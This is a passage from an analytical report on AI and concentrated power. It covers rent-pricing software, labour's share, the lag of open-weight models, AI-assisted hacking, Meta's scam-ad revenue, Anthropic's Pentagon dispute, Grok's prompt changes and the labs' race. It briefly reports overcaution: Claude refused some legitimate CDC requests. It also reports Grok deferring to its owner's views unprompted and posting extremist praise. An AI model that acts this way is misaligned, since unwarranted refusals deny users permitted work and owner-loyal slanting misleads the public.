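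Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by estimating how readily tenants move when rents change. They then tested whether the rents were better explained by each landlord maximising its own profit or by all users of the same software maximising their combined profit. The second explanation fitted better, but only among users of the same software. They estimated the extra cost at $25 a month for each of about 4.2 million homes. They don't know how the software produces this result and don't say that it is illegal.

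The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) gave a much higher figure of $70 a month, or 4 per cent of rent, but it assumed that coordination was taking place. Doane, Froeb and colleagues, who are sceptical of the legal case against the software, put the effect at about 1.5 per cent. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 is close to that, at 1.4 per cent of the $1,750 rent implied by the White House figures. The lower figures seem better supported. They are too small to explain why American rents are high, but they add up to a lot of money.

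Ownership figures would not show this kind of concentration. In December 2017 RealPage, which made one of the two main programs, bought the other, and over 95 per cent of adopters became its customers. The buildings still belonged to many landlords, but one company was recommending most of the rents set with software. Calder-Wang and Kim found no clear sign that users of one program coordinated with users of the other after the merger, perhaps because RealPage kept the programs separate at first.

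Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could run a pricing program on simulated markets before anyone uses it and see whether it punishes price cuts. This is an advantage of software over human managers, whose thinking regulators can't inspect.

### Are people becoming less necessary?

Gradual disempowerment depends on the economy needing people less. People most often cite labour's share of income as evidence of this. In the third quarter of 2026, American employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country. According to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026), this puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

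The level depends a good deal on what one counts. Suppose an economy earns 100. Employees receive 50, self-employed people earn 5 for their work, and 17 goes only to replacing worn-out buildings and machines.

| Measure of labour's share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Employee pay as a share of all income | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| The same, with the work of the self-employed | 55 / 100 | 55% |
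| The same, after subtracting wear and tear | 55 / 83 | 66% |

The 49.6 per cent is a measure of the first kind. It falls if employees become self-employed, even if they do the same work for the same money. It also falls if companies replace long-lived buildings with computer chips that wear out in a few years, because gross income includes the cost of wear and tear. The AI boom involves buying many chips. Other official measures cover only business, so they can move differently. A falling share doesn't necessarily mean falling pay, since other income may be growing faster.

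Much of the decline happened too early for AI to have caused it. The share fell from about 58 per cent in 1970 to about 53 per cent in the early 2010s, before AI could do much office work. Economists have attributed that earlier fall to globalisation, weaker unions, older kinds of automation and the growth of very profitable companies, among other things, and all of these could still be lowering the share.

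If AI were now replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that it had risen by 2.1 per cent in a year, a rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years. AI could still be lowering labour's share without replacing workers, by bringing large profits to companies that sell chips and computing power. The figures are compatible with AI having caused a fair part of the recent fall in labour's share or hardly any of it.

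Labour's share is also only a proxy for how much workers are needed. If hospitals found a way to pay nurses less, labour's share would fall, but hospitals would need nurses just as much. For a government, the source of its tax revenue matters more. In 2024 payroll taxes supplied about a third of US federal revenue and corporate income tax about a tenth, so the federal government was still far from relying on the profits of AI companies. A reversal of that ratio would be a better warning sign than a further one-point fall in labour's share.

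### How far ahead the leading companies are

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a few companies can keep an ability to themselves only until open-weight models match it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity alone at six to seven months.

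If the length of tasks that AI models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a model three months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long, and one six and a half months behind can handle tasks less than a third as long. The gap in task length, measured in hours, would keep growing even if the lag in months stayed the same.

These comparisons also leave out models that the companies haven't released. An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May, and in October an internal Anthropic model found a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science. If a company uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, a rival that depends on open weights is six months behind instead of three. Outsiders mostly can't tell how long companies use models before releasing them, though Anthropic announced in October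 that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'.

Computing power is more concentrated than the models are. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their data and China 15 per cent. Companies' share had grown from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent, with most of the gain coming from the shares of governments and universities. Their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain. Capability also depends on algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent progress, though he still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

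What people can do with an AI model depends partly on how much money they have. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that open models may not spread power much if the best closed models stay ahead, or if profiting from an open model takes a lot of capital. A student and a bank can download the same open model, but the bank can afford to run 10,000 copies of it. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a slump in the AI industry could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals, as happened with the railroads.

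There is also evidence that access to AI is spreading. Companies in China, the United States and France have all released large open-weight models in recent months. According to The Rundown AI (December 2026), the model Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. For many purposes, the cheaper model is better value. More than a billion people use AI, but using a company's chatbot gives them no say over what it is trained to do.

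So far, no company seems to have a long lead in models the public can use, which makes the scenarios that depend on exclusive access less likely for now. The evidence is much weaker for models the public can't use, which matter most in those scenarios.

### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

The spread of AI also causes harm, as the vulnerable world hypothesis would predict. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones.

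Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day.

The eightfold increase is hard to dismiss, but it isn't a count of AI attacks, because the article says only that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. A stolen password looks much the same whether a person or an AI agent used it, so investigators often have to infer AI use from the speed or persistence of an attack. One breach at a company that stores data for others can also lead to many reports. The figures also don't separate lone amateurs from established gangs or governments, so they can't show how many people have gained a power they previously lacked.

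The British agency thought that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Such attacks are far less dangerous than one person being able to destroy a city, which weakens the case for responding with mass surveillance. Banning open-weight models would also leave attackers with resold access to closed ones, and it would remove one of the main limits on how long the leading companies keep their advantage.

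## Internal documents and court records

Emails, presentations and sworn testimony can reveal intentions that the German petrol prices could not. Researchers need to read them alongside the actor's own explanation, because a memo can make a rejected proposal look like a policy.

### Meta and scam advertising

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns almost all its revenue from advertising, so it usually loses money when it turns an advertiser away. If the advertiser is a fraudster, most of the harm is an externality that falls on the people who believe the advertisement. In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed this in November 2025, in the first of a series of articles based on internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes later honoured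 and republished the series, part of which Horwitz wrote with Engen Tham.

The estimate of 10 per cent of revenue covers advertisements for illegal gambling and banned medical products as well as scams. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called it "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a better one. A narrower internal figure, for advertisements with clear signs of fraud, was $7 billion a year, or about 4 per cent of revenue.

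Automation makes fraud on this scale possible. Meta's staff estimated that users saw 15 billion of these clearly suspicious advertisements a day. Its software chooses advertisements to match people's interests, so someone who clicks on one scam is likely to see more. Horwitz tested the system by advertising a return of 10 per cent a week, which compounds to more than 14,000 per cent a year. Meta ran the advertisements, and its AI tool suggested ten new versions, including one with the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

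The same software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster, and Meta bans only those rated at least 95 per cent likely. If the software accurately rates 100 advertisers at 90 per cent, about 90 of them are fraudsters, but Meta bans none of the 100. A 95 per cent threshold implies that banning one honest advertiser is as bad as keeping 19 fraudulent ones (0.95 / 0.05 = 19), a ratio that few of the people who see the advertisements would choose.

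Meta charges suspected fraudsters below the threshold more to win its advertising auctions. This works like a tax on a harmful activity, except that Meta keeps the money. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests both scam reports and total advertising revenue fell at least slightly. If so, the higher prices were not simply a way to profit from fraud.

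According to one document, Meta also barred the team that vets advertisers from taking actions in the first half of 2025 that would lose the company more than 0.15 per cent of revenue, or about $135 million. Revenue lost when legitimate advertisements were blocked by mistake counted towards the limit. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. Its staff wrote in a November 2024 document that the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement would cost. According to the same document, the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to force them to. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that this was the company's policy.

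Taiwan's regulators threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement, and Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers' identities before the deadline. But its software then showed the blocked advertisements more often in other countries, which recovered much of the revenue and, as staff acknowledged, moved the harm to those countries.

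Verifying every advertiser worldwide would have cost Meta about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue ($7.9 billion at 2024 levels). Fines of $1 billion give a company little financial reason to spend that much. Staff estimated that liability for users' losses in Europe and Britain could cost Meta up to $9.3 billion, which is large enough to affect the decision whether to verify advertisers.

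Regulators also need to know how much fraud there is. Japanese officials judged Meta partly by searching its public library of advertisements. Meta's staff identified the names and keywords people searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. They wrote that they wanted such advertisements to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". A Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not require verification. Stone pointed out that Meta removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions reduced the number of scams somewhat, but they reduced the number officials could find in the library much more.

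Meta showed in the second half of 2024 that it could do more, when a special team cut the share of its Chinese advertising revenue that came from banned advertisements from 19 per cent to 9 per cent. The team paused its work after what one document calls "follow-up from Zuck", meaning chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and Meta later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 per cent. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had done. In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Rob Leathern, a former head of Meta's business integrity operations, said that the company could simply drop the partners with the worst records.

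By the end of December 2025, two US senators had called for investigations, the European Commission had formally asked Meta for information, and the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands had sued the company, alleging that it profited from scams. Meta strongly disputes the allegations. Taiwan had also fined Meta about $590,000 that year, an amount the company earns in roughly two minutes.

It is harder to say whether Meta is worse than its rivals because, as Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* notes, no platform publishes how common scams are. As a partial comparison, the article reports that Google removed 415 million scam advertisements in 2024 and Meta had removed 134 million so far in 2025, though a platform with more scams also has more to remove. Better evidence comes from Meta's own staff, who studied forums where scammers discuss their work and concluded that it was easier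 to advertise scams on Meta than on Google.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute, mostly from undisputed facts.

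Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He objected to surveillance because AI makes things possible that existing laws were not written to address. For example, a government can legally buy a great deal of data about its citizens, but it used to need many analysts to make sense of it.

The department had reason to object, since no army wants a supplier to decide which orders it can carry out. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary, told Amodei that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He said that if Anthropic didn't agree within three days, he would take one of two apparently contradictory steps: declare it a risk to the supply chain, or declare it essential to national security and compel it to cooperate.

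Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic was formally designated a supply-chain risk on 3 March. It estimated that these measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, many times the value of the contract.

Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond. The law Hegseth used for the designation concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government's whole case was a four-page memo written after the announcements. Anthropic provided evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not see, change or switch off Claude once the department had installed it. The day after the designation,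 the official who wrote the memo told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, and the company challenged that exclusion in Washington. On 25 September an appeals court there upheld it by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority also rejected the company's claim of retaliation.

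The two rulings concern different laws, so the second did not overturn the first. The department could keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocked the government-wide ban and the wider boycott.

Katsas's worry has some basis. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Nobody has shown any malice, but an unexpected refusal in battle could be just as dangerous as a malicious one. At the hearing in May, the judges in the majority stressed that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that is true of every AI model, and the government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its competitors'. If unpredictability and distrust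 are enough to justify excluding a company, the department could exclude almost any AI company it fell out with.

Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's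 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raises one fear in particular, that of a government with no limits on its tools. A clause in a supplier's contract is a weak substitute for analysts and soldiers who can refuse an unlawful order, especially when the supplier can't see how the government uses its product. It would be weaker still if asking for such a clause could ruin the supplier. Competitors can also weaken a supplier's refusal by making their own deals. OpenAI made one with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

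The opposite fear is that a private company will be able to veto public decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. The department's best evidence is one official's testimony that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception. Voters didn't choose Amodei and can't remove him. Another company might use the same leverage to stop its government from defending an ally.

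The first fear has more support in this case. Anthropic's "veto" was mostly the ability to refuse a sale, and the department had other suppliers. The government's punishment reached business unrelated to the military. The other fear would gain support if one company had a model that no rival could match.

Neither side is well placed to decide how much surveillance Americans should accept. "All lawful uses" would be a good standard if Congress kept the law up to date. Until it does, other companies may hesitate to rely on Anthropic's victory before Judge Lin. Guariglia (2026) notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Lin left open whether a company's choice of limits is itself protected speech. A company that refused the same work without publicly criticising the government might therefore have a weaker First Amendment claim.

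### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk controls both xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and X, where Grok answers users in public. An owner who wants to slant a newspaper needs editors and reporters to go along, but a chatbot's owner can change its system prompt, the written instructions the model receives before each conversation. A single sentence in that prompt can affect millions of answers the same day.

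| Date | What happened | Explanation from xAI or Musk |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | A recently hired employee made the change without approval |
| May 2025 | Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations | Someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt |
| July 2025 | After new instructions not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, Grok posted praise of Hitler | A faulty update, live for 16 hours, made Grok echo extremist posts by users |
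| July 2025 | Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions | The model inferred that it should find out what its company thought |
| November 2025 | Grok rated Musk above star athletes and great thinkers | Users had manipulated Grok with misleading prompts |

The February and May incidents show that one person with access could change what Grok told everyone. This is alarming whoever that person was, though the incidents don't show that Musk ordered anything. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring.

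The programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and it searched X for Musk's posts. He found no instruction in the prompt to do this, and thought the searches probably came from Grok's knowledge that Musk owned xAI. His explanation is consistent with xAI's account. xAI then added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. If the explanation is right, an AI system can become loyal to its owner without anyone asking it to, like the robots in Forethought's example.

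There is clearer evidence of Musk's own influence on Grok, which he could change quickly but not very precisely. In July 2025 he promised to fix what he called an "idiotic" answer, in which Grok had named misinformation as a leading threat to Western civilisation. The next day a new version gave low birth rates as the answer, The New York Times reported that September. The newspaper also put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half of them and to the left on about a third.

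Users noticed the crudest changes within hours, and xAI reversed several of them. The published prompts made these changes easier to notice, but they wouldn't reveal a slant introduced during training. Large customers were not a reliable check either. Six days after Grok's posts about Hitler, the Department of Defense announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside its agreement with Anthropic.

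### The laboratories' race

Court records also show how fear of one powerful AI company helped create others. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, which made some of the founders' emails public. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected to a structure that might let Musk become a dictator. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023.

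The companies' leaders say that slowing down alone would achieve little. Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that if one company stopped, others would build the technology almost as quickly, and that if all the companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. The following month, Anthropic dropped a commitment to halt training unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI's safety policy of April 2025 lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Each of these decisions is understandable, but together they mean that the least careful company can lower the others' standards.

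A pause would also be expensive for a company acting alone. Open-weight models are only about three months behind, so after a 90-day delay its customers could download a model about as good as the one it held back. If every company waited, each would lose much less money.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general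 pause.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text.

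Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results and can make it more capable without improving its perplexity. This is another example of the multitask problem, with the laboratories as the agents.

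David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Established companies often benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a laboratory with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half.

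The charge is plausible but incomplete. Amodei's rules would apply to frontier laboratories, so they would not affect most start-ups until those companies had nearly caught up. The rules would also slow the leaders down and give outsiders the power to stop their most valuable projects. A company can benefit from a good rule, so its motives don't show whether the rule is good. The details would show more, such as whether the law exempts smaller developers and whether the evaluators can publish without the companies' approval.

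Another risk of Amodei's proposal is that the government could block a critic's training by calling it dangerous. Three months earlier, Lin had found that the government misused a narrower security power against Anthropic itself. The power to block training would be safer if an independent agency held it, under published criteria and with a quick appeal to a court.

The leaders' statements are weak evidence of what they would accept, because they risk little by supporting a law until it has a chance of passing. Their companies' lobbying on the law's details, and their internal discussions about it, would be better evidence.

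### What the records leave out

Leaks and lawsuits can make misconduct look more common than it is, because they may be more likely to expose documents at companies that behave badly. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 companies behave badly, and that internal documents become public at one in ten of those but only one in a thousand of the rest. About six companies' documents would become public, and five of the six would reveal misconduct, although only one company in 20 was behaving badly. Leaks and lawsuits can also miss misconduct, because a company with no embarrassing documents may have careful lawyers or loyal staff.

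Even a large collection of documents is incomplete. Stone said that the Meta documents "present a selective view", and journalists do tend to quote the most striking passages. Meta could correct this by publishing more of the documents or a revised estimate of its scam revenue. Court files are also incomplete, because lawyers can withhold legal advice and settlements often end a case before the other side has seen everything. In Anthropic's case, the government compiled the official record of its own decision, and some of the most important evidence, including the "very close" email, came from outside that record.

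These records also depend on employees. A Meta employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints. If AI systems did such work, they might keep much more detailed logs, but outsiders would see those logs only if a court or regulator could demand them.
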